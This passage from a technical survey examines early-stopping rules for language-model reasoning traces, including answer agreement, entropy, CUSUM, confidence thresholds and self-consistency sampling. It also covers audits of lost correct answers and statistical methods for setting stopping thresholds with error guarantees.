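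Liu and Wang use a similar rule in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*. They ask the model for an answer after each sentence of its reasoning and stop once it gives the same answer ten times in a row. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual search questions, this rule cut token use by more than 40% and improved accuracy. Across five benchmarks and five models, this rule and two others they tested saved many tokens with little or no loss of accuracy. The rule could still stop a long calculation too early if the model repeats an early guess for ten sentences before reaching the step that corrects it.

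The number of matching answers means little unless we also know how much reasoning separates them, as the problem about Allen's age shows. With the probes at least 128 tokens apart, a rule that requires three matching answers would have stopped at 1,024 tokens with the correct answer, only 36 tokens before the trace ended. With a probe every 64 tokens, the one at 64 would probably have returned 99, like those at 0 and 128, and the same rule would then have stopped at 128 tokens with that wrong answer.

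Fu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that a sufficiently long run of stable answers approaches the answer the full trace would give. The argument assumes that the model's answer distribution eventually settles permanently. The number of probes required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so an error of 0.1 implies hundreds of probes, ignoring constants. Practical rules use far fewer; Yang and colleagues ran Dynasor with three. Even where the argument applies, the full trace's answer may be wrong.

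### A lasting fall in entropy: CUSUM

A brief dip in entropy can trigger a threshold rule. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead accumulate evidence that entropy has fallen and stayed low. They measure the token entropy of a provisional answer, averaged over its tokens.

They studied this signal in 100 problems from coding, mathematics, science and logic, and described two phases. In the uncertainty region, entropy is high and fewer than 20% of provisional answers are correct. Entropy then falls sharply, and in the confidence region more than 60% are correct. The change between regions came about 30–34% of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52–56% on hard ones.

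The average curve looks abrupt because the researchers aligned the traces at their steepest fall in entropy before averaging them. Of the individual traces, however, 63% returned to the uncertainty region at least once after first appearing to leave it, 36% made a single lasting transition, and 1% never made one. Laaouach, by contrast, reports that entropy fell steadily in most cases. The difference may be due to HALT-CoT's easier questions and shorter solutions.

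CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is an established statistical method for detecting a lasting change in a series of measurements. Xu and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. Using 100 existing traces, build one histogram of entropies from the uncertainty region and one from the confidence region.
2. In a new trace, probe every 128 tokens and measure the entropy.
3. Take the logarithm of how much more likely that entropy is under the confidence histogram than under the uncertainty histogram. The result is positive if the reading looks confident and negative if it looks uncertain.
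4. Add it to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
5. Stop when the total reaches a threshold *h*.

If *Z*ᵢ is the evidence from probe *i*, the total is:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+Z_i)$$

In this invented example, each low reading adds 2, each high one subtracts 3, and *h* is 8:

| Probe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | high | low | low | high | low | low | low | low |
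| Evidence | −3 | +2 | +2 | −3 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

A rule that stops at the first low reading would stop at probe 2, while CUSUM stops at probe 8.

Xu and colleagues compared the rules using three models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all nine combinations, the results were:

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Reduction |
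|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 64.3% | 13,814 | |
| CUSUM | 63.1% | 12,413 | 10% |
| DEER | 59.8% | 12,558 | 9% |
| Dynasor | 58.7% | 12,608 | 9% |

CUSUM lost 1.3 points of accuracy, far less than the other two rules at similar savings. However, some of the results for the other rules look doubtful. With the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on GPQA Diamond, Dynasor cut tokens by only 3% but halved accuracy to 19%, which is worse than guessing. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Dynasor raised the same model's accuracy on that benchmark by nearly 7 points. Differences in token limits or in how the software extracted answers may explain the discrepancy. Without the 19% result, CUSUM would still be ahead of Dynasor, but by less.

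CUSUM's advantage was greatest on traces that moved back and forth between the two regions. For the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, CUSUM lost 1.5 points of accuracy on these traces, while Dynasor lost 8.7 and DEER lost 14.6. The accuracies in this breakdown imply an overall accuracy of about 62% with full reasoning, but the main results give 41% for the same model and benchmark. The comparison between rules is therefore more trustworthy than the accuracies themselves.

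The high thresholds are also why the savings are modest. Xu and colleagues used *h* = 35, 65 and 125 for the three models, and calculate that these delay stopping by about 40 to 95 probes after the transition, or roughly 5,000 to 12,000 tokens at 128 tokens per probe. They chose this margin because accuracy keeps improving for about 20 probes after entropy falls. Much of the reliability of CUSUM therefore probably comes from waiting longer, and CUSUM will save little on traces of a few thousand tokens.

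The rule detects that a model has settled on an answer, right or wrong. On AIME 2025, CUSUM shortened traces by 20% when the model settled on a wrong answer and by 13% when it settled on a correct one. It also changed about 4% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Xu and colleagues used the same thresholds on programming problems, where accuracy fell from 90.9% to 86.6%, the same as with DEER.

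### Drawing fewer independent samples

Agreement between answers is stronger evidence when each answer comes from a separate trace. Ten consecutive probes late in a single trace will almost always agree, because each one follows nearly the same text. If a model's traces are evenly split between two answers, ten independent traces would all agree only 0.2% of the time.

Some rules use this to reduce the cost of self-consistency, the majority vote over many full traces. In *Adaptive-Consistency*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, check after each sample whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead:

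1. Count the votes for the most common answer (*v*₁) and the second most common (*v*₂).
2. Consider only these two answers, and treat every possible share for the leader as equally likely before seeing the votes.
3. Calculate the probability, given the votes, that the leader's true share is above one half. This is the part of a Beta(*v*₁ + 1, *v*₂ + 1) distribution above 0.5.
4. Stop if the probability exceeds 0.95 or the number of samples reaches 40.

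If all the samples agree, the probability is 1 − 0.5^(*v*₁+1), so four matching answers are enough, with a probability of 96.9%. Disagreement raises the number required:

| Votes for the second answer | Votes the leader needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 |

Across 17 datasets and three models, this rule reduced the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed 10 samples instead of 40, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed about 22.

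The 95% applies to whether the leader is the model's most likely answer, not to whether that answer is correct. If a model repeats a misconception in nearly every trace, four samples will usually agree on the wrong answer, and drawing forty would not correct it.

In *Escape Sky-high Cost*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) propose a simpler rule called early-stopping self-consistency. They draw samples in windows of five (eight for MATH) and stop when all the answers in a window are the same, which means the window's entropy is zero. If no window is unanimous, they take a majority vote over all the samples.

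With GPT-4, the average number of samples on GSM8K fell from 40 to 8, with no change in accuracy. On MATH it fell from 64 to 42. Llama-2-7B still needed more than 62 of the 64 samples on MATH, because its answers rarely agreed. In every test, accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the full vote.

Li and colleagues calculate that when all eight answers in a window agree, the probability that they differ from the model's most likely answer is at most 0.2%, but the normal approximation they use is slightly too optimistic here. An answer that isn't the most likely one has a probability of at most 0.5, so the chance that it fills a window of eight is at most 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. For a window of five, the limit is 3.1%. These limits apply to each window, so the risk grows if the rule checks several. The actual risk is usually much lower, because the second most likely answer rarely has a probability close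 to 0.5.

A builder can strengthen the evidence further by varying how the model solves the problem. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between solutions reasoned in words and solutions written as programs, and treats agreement between the two as a very strong signal. It also runs the Beta test, in case one method produces a clear majority that the other doesn't match. Different methods are less likely to lead to the same mistake, though the model can still misread the question the same way in both.

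These rules save computation only for an operator who would otherwise generate many traces and vote over their answers. For an operator who normally generates one trace, *Adaptive-Consistency* uses at least four times as much computation. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy was 87.7% with one greedy answer and 89.3% with early-stopping self-consistency, which used eight samples on average.

### Matching the rule to the system

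The choice depends first on what the operator can access. Rules that check whether answers match need only text, but Dynasor must also be able to interrupt and resume a trace. HALT-CoT, DEER, CUSUM and EAT need token probabilities, though EAT can get them from a second model. HALT-CoT best suits yes/no and multiple-choice questions, where the list of candidate answers is complete.

Probes also take time. In a timing test on AIME 2025, Xu and colleagues found that Dynasor cut tokens by 12% but response time by only 2%. DEER cut tokens by 17% and time by 9%, while CUSUM cut tokens by 19% and time by 17%. An operator should therefore measure response time and computing cost with the probes included.

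A fixed token limit is also a useful baseline for testing each rule, since it requires no probes. If a rule isn't more accurate than a fixed limit that uses the same total compute, the operator has little reason to use it. For long traces on hard questions, CUSUM has the best evidence among the rules that stop a single trace, although that evidence comes mainly from one paper and the savings are small.

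| Rule | What it reads | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALT-CoT | Entropy over candidate answers after each step | Token probabilities, a list of candidates and a threshold for each task | The list includes the correct answer, and a low reading is not a brief dip |
| DEER | Average token probability of a trial answer at words such as "Wait" | Token probabilities and a model that writes such words | High confidence in the trial answer means that the model has reasoned enough |
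| EAT | Changes in the entropy of the first token after the reasoning | The text of the trace, and token probabilities from the model or a proxy | Steady entropy means that more reasoning won't help |
| Dynasor, and Liu and Wang's rule | Agreement among successive provisional answers | A trace that the software can interrupt, and answers that it can match | An answer that has stopped changing will not change later |
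| CUSUM | Accumulated evidence that the entropy of provisional answers is low | Token probabilities and about 100 traces for setting up the rule | New traces resemble those traces, and lasting low entropy means the model has settled |
| *Adaptive-Consistency* | Votes for the two most common answers | At least four full traces per question | Samples are independent, and the model's most likely answer is the one to return |
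| Early-stopping self-consistency | Unanimity within a window of samples | At least five full traces per question | The same as *Adaptive-Consistency* |

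## Counting the correct answers that early stopping loses

Tests of stopping rules usually report accuracy with and without early stopping, which gives only the net effect. Suppose a rule turns 50 correct answers into wrong ones and 40 wrong answers into correct ones on a set of 1,000 questions. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, but the rule has lost 50 answers that full reasoning would have got right. To count these losses, a builder needs to know how each trace would have continued after the stop.

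### Replaying a rule on saved traces

The way to find out is to let every trace finish and apply the stopping rule afterwards:

1. Generate one complete trace for each labelled question, with the model, settings and token limit that the deployed system will use. Save the trace and its final answer.
2. Cut each saved trace at regular intervals and insert a probe at each cut. Save the provisional answer, its token probabilities and the length of the probe's output.
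3. Go through the saved probes in order, giving the rule only what it would have had at that point in live use. Record where it stops and which answer it returns.
4. Add the cost of every probe up to the stop.
5. Compare the returned answer with the trace's own final answer and with the correct answer.

The probes never enter the saved traces, so a builder can compare thousands of rules on the same reasoning without generating new traces. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* points out that a replayed rule makes the same decisions as a live one if it gets the same probe results and doesn't alter the trace.

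Suppose a full trace has *B* tokens, the rule stops after *s* of them, and the probes up to that point have produced *p* tokens. Then:

$$\text{gross saving} = \frac{B-s}{B} \qquad\qquad \text{net saving} = \frac{B-s-p}{B}$$

For example, if a 4,000-token trace has a 20-token probe every 64 tokens, stopping at token 2,560 gives a gross saving of 36%. The 40 probes up to that point add 800 tokens, so the net saving is 16%.

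Early stopping can also save less computation than it appears to, for two reasons. Some models keep reasoning inside the final answer after the software has ended the trace. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* found signs of this in nearly half of the earliest exits by Qwen3.5-4B, so the audit should also count tokens after the stop. Each probe also makes the model reprocess the whole trace so far, unless the software reuses stored computations. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, calculated that regular probing would make the model reread 11 to 53 times as many tokens as full reasoning generates. They leave this rereading out of their savings because serving software can usually avoid it, but an operator who can't reuse the computations may use more computation on probing than early stopping saves.

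The last step sorts the stops by their effect:

| Answer at the stop | Final answer of the full trace | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Saves tokens |
| Wrong | Correct | Prevents a correction |
| Correct | Wrong | Keeps a correct answer that the trace would have spoiled |
| Wrong | Wrong | Saves tokens, with no effect on accuracy |

*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) marks the earliest point at which a trace reaches its own final answer. Stopping there saves the most reasoning that any rule could save without changing the answer.

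### An audit of 3,520 agreement rules

Mo and colleagues used this kind of replay to test rules that, like Dynasor's, stop when successive provisional answers agree. They asked whether any such rule saves a useful number of tokens while losing little accuracy, and whether a developer could choose it once and reuse it elsewhere.

They generated traces with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on three mathematics benchmarks: MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. They used three random seeds, for a total of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and seed. They put 60% of the problems in a training set, 20% in a development set for choosing a rule, and 20% in a test set.

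Each rule checks the last 1 to 30 provisional answers and stops if at least 60%, at least 80% or all of them match. The 3,520 rules also differ in how often the software probes for an answer, how many tokens must pass before it may stop, and whether it ignores badly formed answers or ones containing words such as "wait".

Before looking at the test data, they fixed three sets of conditions, which they call gates. To pass a gate, a rule had to meet every condition in its row:

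| Gate | Largest loss of accuracy | Smallest net saving | Combinations in which the rule must save tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 point | 10% | 80% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 80% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 70% |

They describe the study as preregistered, meaning that they recorded the plan with a digital fingerprint in their own repository rather than in an outside registry.

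None of the 3,520 rules passed any gate on the development set. Only 40 kept the loss of accuracy within one point, and those saved at most 0.2% of tokens. Among rules that saved at least 10% of tokens, the smallest loss of accuracy was 2.7 points, and among those that saved 20%, it was 6.2 points. No rule passed even before subtracting the tokens used by probes, so those tokens were not the main obstacle.

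The exact count of zero depends partly on how the researchers averaged. They gave all 18 combinations equal weight, but the development set has only six AIME problems per combination. Losing one of those problems in one combination lowers the overall average by 0.93 points, nearly all the loss the conservative gate allows. When they weighted every problem equally, the best rule within the one-point limit saved 9.1%, short of the required 10%.

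The choice of problems mattered too. The 478 rules that passed the conservative gate on the training set lost a median of 4.5 points on the development set but only 0.6 on the test set, where 364 of them would have passed. A study with only one set of problems could therefore easily have reported a success. Mo and colleagues trace the difference mainly to the small AMC and AIME sets, so the audit is stronger evidence for the claim that a builder can't reliably pick a safe agreement rule from a small sample than for the claim that no such rule could work.

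The overall trade-off was more stable. Rules that lost more accuracy on the development set also lost more on the test set (a correlation of 0.98) and on two held-out models (0.97 and 0.94). No rule passed the conservative gate on either held-out model, but a few passed the looser gates on the larger one, which has 32 billion parameters.

Mo and colleagues also replayed Dynasor's single-trace rule with its released software's default setting, which stops after three matching answers. The rule saved 77–90% of tokens but lost 56–70 points of accuracy. Xu and colleagues measured a loss of under 6 points with their version, which saved a much smaller share of tokens, so a result for "Dynasor" is hard to interpret without the settings.

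### What the stops cut off

One MATH-500 problem illustrates the typical failure. The distilled model, probed every 64 tokens, returned 37 ten times in a row. A rule requiring three matching answers stopped at token 256 and returned 37. The full trace later reached the correct answer, 46.

If the stop came at the third 37, the run began at token 128 and lasted until token 704. A rule requiring eight matches would have stopped at token 576, also with the wrong answer. A rule requiring twelve would not have stopped during this run, but it would have taken longer to stop on every other problem.

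To see how often this happens, Mo and colleagues took one rule that requires all the recent answers to match, varied only the number of answers, and replayed it on all 3,420 traces from the two main models. With twelve matching answers required, it saved 32% of tokens. Among traces that finished within the token limit, it stopped 2,045, and in 216 of these it returned an answer that the trace later left:

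- In 155 cases, the returned answer was wrong and the trace would have corrected it.
- In 45 cases, the trace would have moved to a different wrong answer.
- In 16 cases, the returned answer was correct and the trace would have ended on a wrong one.

Some imbalance was inevitable because most of these traces end correctly, so early stopping can lose more correct answers than it can gain. But regardless of the ratio, the 155 lost corrections amount to 4.5% of all the traces.

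Requiring more agreement reduces the losses mainly by making the rule stop later and less often:

| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer the trace later left | Corrections prevented | Correct answers kept | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1,751 | 41 | 92% |
| 3 | 34% | 879 | 47 | 76% |
| 5 | 21% | 485 | 52 | 60% |
| 8 | 14% | 269 | 54 | 44% |
| 12 | 11% | 155 | 57 | 32% |
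| 16 | 9% | 100 | 52 | 24% |
| 24 | 7% | 42 | 40 | 13% |
| 30 | 7% | 30 | 39 | 8% |

The fourth column has 57 for twelve answers instead of 16 because it also includes traces that hit the token limit, which the researchers scored as wrong. The higher figure applies to an operator who enforces the same limit and gives no answer when a trace reaches it. By that count, requiring thirty matches gains slightly more correct answers than it loses, but saves only 8% of tokens.

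### How many correct answers could stopping save?

A single saved trace records only one way the reasoning could have continued. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measured more directly the chance of losing a correct answer. They generated four new continuations from each of 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model had a correct provisional answer on a MATH-500 problem. They chose the points without looking at how the original traces ended.

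Continuing to reason lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Even a rule that used the correct answer to pick the best checkpoint would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Developers should therefore expect early stopping to save tokens but not to improve accuracy much.

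Zhou and colleagues also explain why predicting whether a trace will end correctly isn't enough to decide when to stop. At any point in a trace, the expected gain in accuracy from stopping is

$$P(\text{correct if stopped now}) - P(\text{correct if continued})$$

Suppose two reasoning traces each have a 50% chance of ending with a correct answer if they continue. If stopped now, the first has a 75% chance of being correct and the second has a 25% chance. Stopping therefore raises the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points for the first trace and lowers it by 25 for the second. A score that predicts only the final outcome gives both traces 50%, so it can't distinguish them.

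Researchers often plot accuracy at each length for only the traces still running, which can exaggerate the benefit of stopping. Suppose three of four traces have correct answers and two of those three finish. Accuracy among the running traces drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy among the traces that continued rose by 20.0 points, but removing the finished traces, most of them correct, lowered the average by 24.4. An audit avoids this error by following the same traces throughout.

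### Why the answer can repeat before the reasoning is finished

According to Mo and colleagues, a probe forces the model to answer even when its reasoning has barely begun, so the answer may not be one it had already reached. If the next probe uses the same words after slightly more text, the model may give the same placeholder again. Ten matching answers then show that the model keeps responding to the request in the same way, not that it has finished reasoning.

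In one trace, the model returned 0 for the first 27 probes, covering nearly half of the 3,683 tokens, before reaching the correct answer of −24/25. Even a rule requiring 24 matching answers would have stopped on 0. In another trace, the question asked what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. The model returned the letter D at every probe from token 384 to token 1,600, although the question had no lettered options. The correct answer, 1/8, appeared only at the last probe.

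The researchers tested this explanation by cutting the same traces at the same points and requesting the answer with two different phrases. The two phrases produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. If the model had settled on a wrong answer early in the trace, both phrases should usually have produced it.

Average accuracy can hide this effect. Over all 46,360 pairs of probes, the two phrases differed in accuracy by only 0.9 points. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) likewise found that three probe wordings led to nearly the same overall accuracy on an arithmetic game. These results are compatible with the 54%, because two phrases can produce different wrong answers and still be equally accurate. Comparing the answers themselves, particularly those from early in the trace, is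 therefore a better way to check a probe's wording.

Two annotators also examined 134 cases in which successive probes had agreed on a wrong answer:

| What had happened | Share |
|---|---|
| The model had not yet settled on an answer | 56.7% |
| The probe had produced an answer of the wrong form, such as an option letter | 18.7% |
| The model had settled on a wrong answer | 24.6% |

All 134 cases came from one model, one benchmark and one seed, under a stopping rule that needed only a few matching answers. Such a rule stops early, when placeholders are most common, so a stricter rule would probably give different shares. Neither this exercise nor the rewording test fully isolates the cause, but together they make the explanation plausible.

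Zhou and colleagues chose 90 points in reasoning traces where the model had a correct answer, and inserted a sentence that claimed an earlier mistake and gave a wrong answer. When probed immediately afterwards, the model answered correctly only 32% of the time. When it continued reasoning instead, it ended on the correct answer 94% of the time, almost as often as without the false hint. A provisional answer can therefore change greatly with little effect on the likely outcome of the trace.

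### DEER passed the same gates

Early stopping did work on these traces with a different signal. Mo and colleagues replayed a version of DEER, which checks the model's confidence in a trial answer at words such as "Wait", and it passed all three gates:

| Confidence threshold | Accuracy lost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.33 points | 28.2% |
| 0.99 | 1.03 points | 29.6% |
| 0.97 | 2.75 points | 31.9% |
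| 0.95 | 5.87 points | 34.8% |
| 0.90 | 11.43 points | 42.6% |

DEER also passed on the test set and on the two held-out models, but its result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.95, the value Yang and colleagues used, it lost more accuracy than any gate allows.

DEER differs from the agreement rules both in what it measures and in where it measures it, so the researchers swapped the two separately. They looked for the largest net saving with at most one point of accuracy lost:

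| Signal | At regular intervals | At words such as "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Confidence | 13.9% | 28.3% |

Both changes increased the token savings, but moving agreement checks to DEER's positions didn't make them safer when the savings were large enough to be useful. At a 20% token saving, an agreement rule lost 6.2 points with checks at regular intervals and 10.2 points with checks at DEER's positions.

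*Stop When Reasoning Converges* reports less favourable results for confidence. It checks confidence after every reasoning step across five models and five benchmarks, with a threshold of 0.95. The first answer to pass was wrong 44% of the time, and in 42% of those cases the full trace would have corrected it. When the rule was instead to stop after three matching answers in a row, the figures were 64% and 55%. Stopping on confidence again did better than stopping on agreement, but at this threshold it still prevented many corrections. The lower threshold and more frequent checks probably explain much of the difference from DEER's good results.

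### PUMA checks the reasoning before the answer

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* proposes a rule called PUMA, which still uses agreement but ignores it until the reasoning starts to repeat itself:

1. Split the trace into steps at paragraph breaks.
2. Use a small language model, trained for this purpose, to measure how similar each step is to the one before. Flag the step if it adds little that is new.
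3. Probe for an answer only at flagged steps.
4. Stop if the model's confidence is above 0.98, the next flagged step gives the same answer, and confidence has not dropped by more than 0.03.

A fallback rule can end a trace after 50 steps if several steps in a row are repetitive and the model's best answer so far had a confidence of at least 0.8.

This would help with a placeholder like 37 if the model was still doing new work while the probes kept returning it. PUMA used 26.2% fewer tokens on average across the five models and five benchmarks, with no loss of average accuracy. Removing its parts one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model gave these results:

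| Version | Accuracy | Token saving |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| PUMA without the check for repetition | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| PUMA without the agreement check | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| PUMA without the confidence check | 53.7% | 55.3% |

Agreement therefore helps somewhat when combined with other checks, but the confidence check matters more. The 2.2-point gain over full reasoning is uncertain because 2.0 of those points come from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On the OlympiadBench problem set, PUMA lost between 0.9 and 2.7 points with each of the three models in the main comparison.

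PUMA may also use more tokens than necessary. *Settle*, which trains a model to stop by itself, used 15.8% fewer tokens than PUMA with Qwen3-4B, at about the same accuracy.

### From agreement to entropy

Mo and colleagues tested agreement between successive probes, not thresholds on answer entropy. They considered a rule based on the entropy of the last few provisional answers, but left it out because this entropy followed agreement so closely. The negative result therefore also applies to rules that stop when the entropy computed from counts of provisional answers within one trace is low.

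It doesn't carry over directly to HALT-CoT, EAT or CUSUM, which use the token probabilities at a probe. Suppose a probe gives 37 a probability of 0.3 and seven other answers 0.1 each. A greedy probe returns 37 every time, so the counted answers have zero entropy, but the probabilities have an entropy of 2.85 bits, so HALT-CoT would continue. If the wording of the probe made a placeholder highly probable, the entropy of the probabilities would also be low, and HALT-CoT could stop too early.

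*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* offers a more direct comparison, because its replay includes EntroCut, a rule based on entropy. It tests newer models and leaves most rules at their default settings. Average accuracy on the mathematics and science benchmarks was:

| Rule | Gemma 4 E4B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 59.0% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
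| EntroCut | 57.4% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 70.9% |
| DEER | 57.3% | 77.3% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 71.5% |
| PUMA | 56.4% | 79.9% | 65.1% | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| Liu and Wang's agreement rule | 57.7% | 74.1% | 65.6% | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| Dynasor | 56.3% | 70.9% | 51.9% | 59.9% | 62.3% |

EntroCut and DEER lost less accuracy than the two agreement rules on every model except Gemma, where the differences were small. But every rule in the table lost accuracy on every model. On Qwen3.5-4B, even EntroCut lost 10 points, while DEER and PUMA, which did well in the other audits, lost 12 and 15. For most of the methods in the comparison, the most common failure was stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer.

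## Setting the threshold and bounding the error

Most of the rules in that last comparison used their default thresholds. An operator who wants to keep the losses below some limit has to set the threshold for their own model and questions. Even if the score is perfectly calibrated, so that 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right, stopping at 0.9 can fail to keep the losses below that limit.

### Why a calibrated score isn't enough

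Suppose a model has a candidate answer with a 50% chance of being right, and the software scores it several times as the reasoning continues. Each score is either 0.9 or 0.1. A right answer gets 0.9 with probability 0.9, and a wrong answer gets it with probability 0.1, independently at each check. Every score is then calibrated, because 90% of the answers that score 0.9 at any given check are right.

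Now let the software stop at the first 0.9. Within *k* checks, it stops on a share 1 − 0.1*ᵏ* of the right answers and 1 − 0.9*ᵏ* of the wrong ones. Right and wrong answers are equally common, so the accuracy of the answers it stops on is:

$$\frac{1-0.1^k}{(1-0.1^k)+(1-0.9^k)}$$

| Checks allowed | Right answers stopped on | Wrong answers stopped on | Accuracy when stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
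| 2 | 99% | 19% | 84% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 27% | 79% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 65% | 61% |

Each extra check gives wrong answers another chance to pass the threshold by luck, while most traces with right answers have already stopped. Probes within one real trace aren't independent, so accuracy should fall more slowly than it would if they were. But probing every 64 tokens means more than 60 checks in a 4,000-token trace.

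The rule goes wrong because it ignores the earlier scores. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 cancel out, so an answer that scores 0.1 and then 0.9 is right only half the time. To combine all the scores, the software would start from even odds, multiply them by 9 for each 0.9 and divide them by 9 for each 0.1. If it stops when the combined score reaches 0.9, then within three checks it stops on 98.1% of the right answers and 10.9% of the wrong ones. Exactly 90% of the answers it stops on are right.

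A score of this kind stays calibrated under any stopping rule that depends only on a trace's history. Such a rule treats all traces with the same history alike, and the score already equals the share of those traces that are right. This is an application of the optional stopping theorem from probability theory, and it requires the score to account for everything the rule uses.

Nobody has a perfect whole-history score for reasoning traces. Developers can approximate one by training a classifier on features such as how long the current answer has persisted. They can also leave the score as it is and measure how often the complete stopping rule is wrong. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach, calibrating the decision to stop rather than its classifier's probabilities.

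Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, set a threshold that allows for repeated checks. Their rule stops a model when phrases such as "impossible to determine" become dense enough to suggest that the question is unanswerable. To set the threshold, they generate traces on answerable questions, record the highest density at any check in each trace, and choose a value near the top of these maxima. With 99 traces and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum. On a new answerable question, the density then has at most a 5% chance of ever crossing the threshold, however many checks the trace contains.

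Xie and colleagues also tried making each check stricter. For a 5% limit on false alarms over 20 checks, each check may raise a false alarm only about 0.26% of the time. This correction assumes that the checks are independent, which they acknowledge is not true of checks along a single trace.

### Which errors to limit

Dong and colleagues limit the lost-correct risk, the share of all questions that full reasoning answers correctly and early stopping does not:

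$$R = P(\text{full reasoning correct, early stopping wrong})$$

Early stopping can lose only questions that full reasoning gets right. The fall in accuracy equals *R*, the share of questions that early stopping loses, minus the share it gains, so keeping *R* below 5% also keeps the fall below five percentage points.

The lost-correct risk is a share of all questions, so it makes the loss look smaller on hard questions, where full reasoning gets fewer answers right. If full reasoning answers 60% of questions correctly, a lost-correct risk of 5% means losing one in twelve of those correct answers.

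Measuring the risk requires correct answers, which can be expensive to collect. Wu and colleagues suggest instead checking whether the answer at the stop matches the answer at the end of the trace, which requires only full traces. If the two match, stopping early didn't lose a correct answer, so a limit on the share of changed answers also limits the lost-correct risk. This limit is stricter than necessary because some changes are from one wrong answer to another.

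### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide a general method for choosing a threshold that keeps a risk below a limit. The guarantee holds however bad the underlying score is, though a bad score will save few tokens. Dong and colleagues apply the method to early stopping as follows:

1. Collect *n* labelled questions from the work the system will do. Generate a full trace for each, with probes.
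2. List the candidate thresholds from the most cautious to the most aggressive, without looking at the results on these questions.
3. For each candidate, count the questions it loses, *k*. Calculate how likely it would be to lose so few if its true risk were exactly at the limit α.
4. Starting with the most cautious candidate, accept each one for which this probability is at most δ, usually 5%. Stop testing at the first failure.
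5. Deploy the accepted candidate with the lowest cost, including its probes. If none is cheaper than full reasoning, let the model finish.

The probability in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution:

$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

With δ at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted candidate has a true risk within the limit. Testing dozens of candidates on the same questions would normally make it likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this because no unsafe candidate can pass unless the first unsafe one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Because the guarantee covers all the accepted candidates at once, the operator can use the same data to pick the one that uses the least compute.

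The observed losses must be well below the limit, especially in a small sample. For a 5% limit and a δ of 5%, the formula gives:

| Labelled questions | Most losses that still pass | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | none can pass | |
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

A stricter limit requires more labelled questions. Even a candidate threshold that loses nothing needs 149 to pass at a 2% limit and 299 at a 1% limit.

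Risk doesn't always fall steadily as the threshold rises, and the method doesn't require it to. If a trace reaches the correct answer, moves to a wrong one and then returns, a low threshold might stop it at the first correct answer and a higher one at the wrong answer. If the thresholds are tested in an order that doesn't match their true risks, testing can end early and reduce the savings, but the guarantee still holds.

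The choice of statistical test affects how much the stopping rule saves. Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative, adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the observed risk, so a candidate that loses nothing needs 600 questions to pass at a 5% limit, compared with 59 under the binomial test. When Dong and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality instead, the average saving of their learned rule fell from 22.7% to 0.9%. Keeping the binomial test but dividing δ among all the thresholds, instead of testing them in order, reduced the saving to 13.8%.

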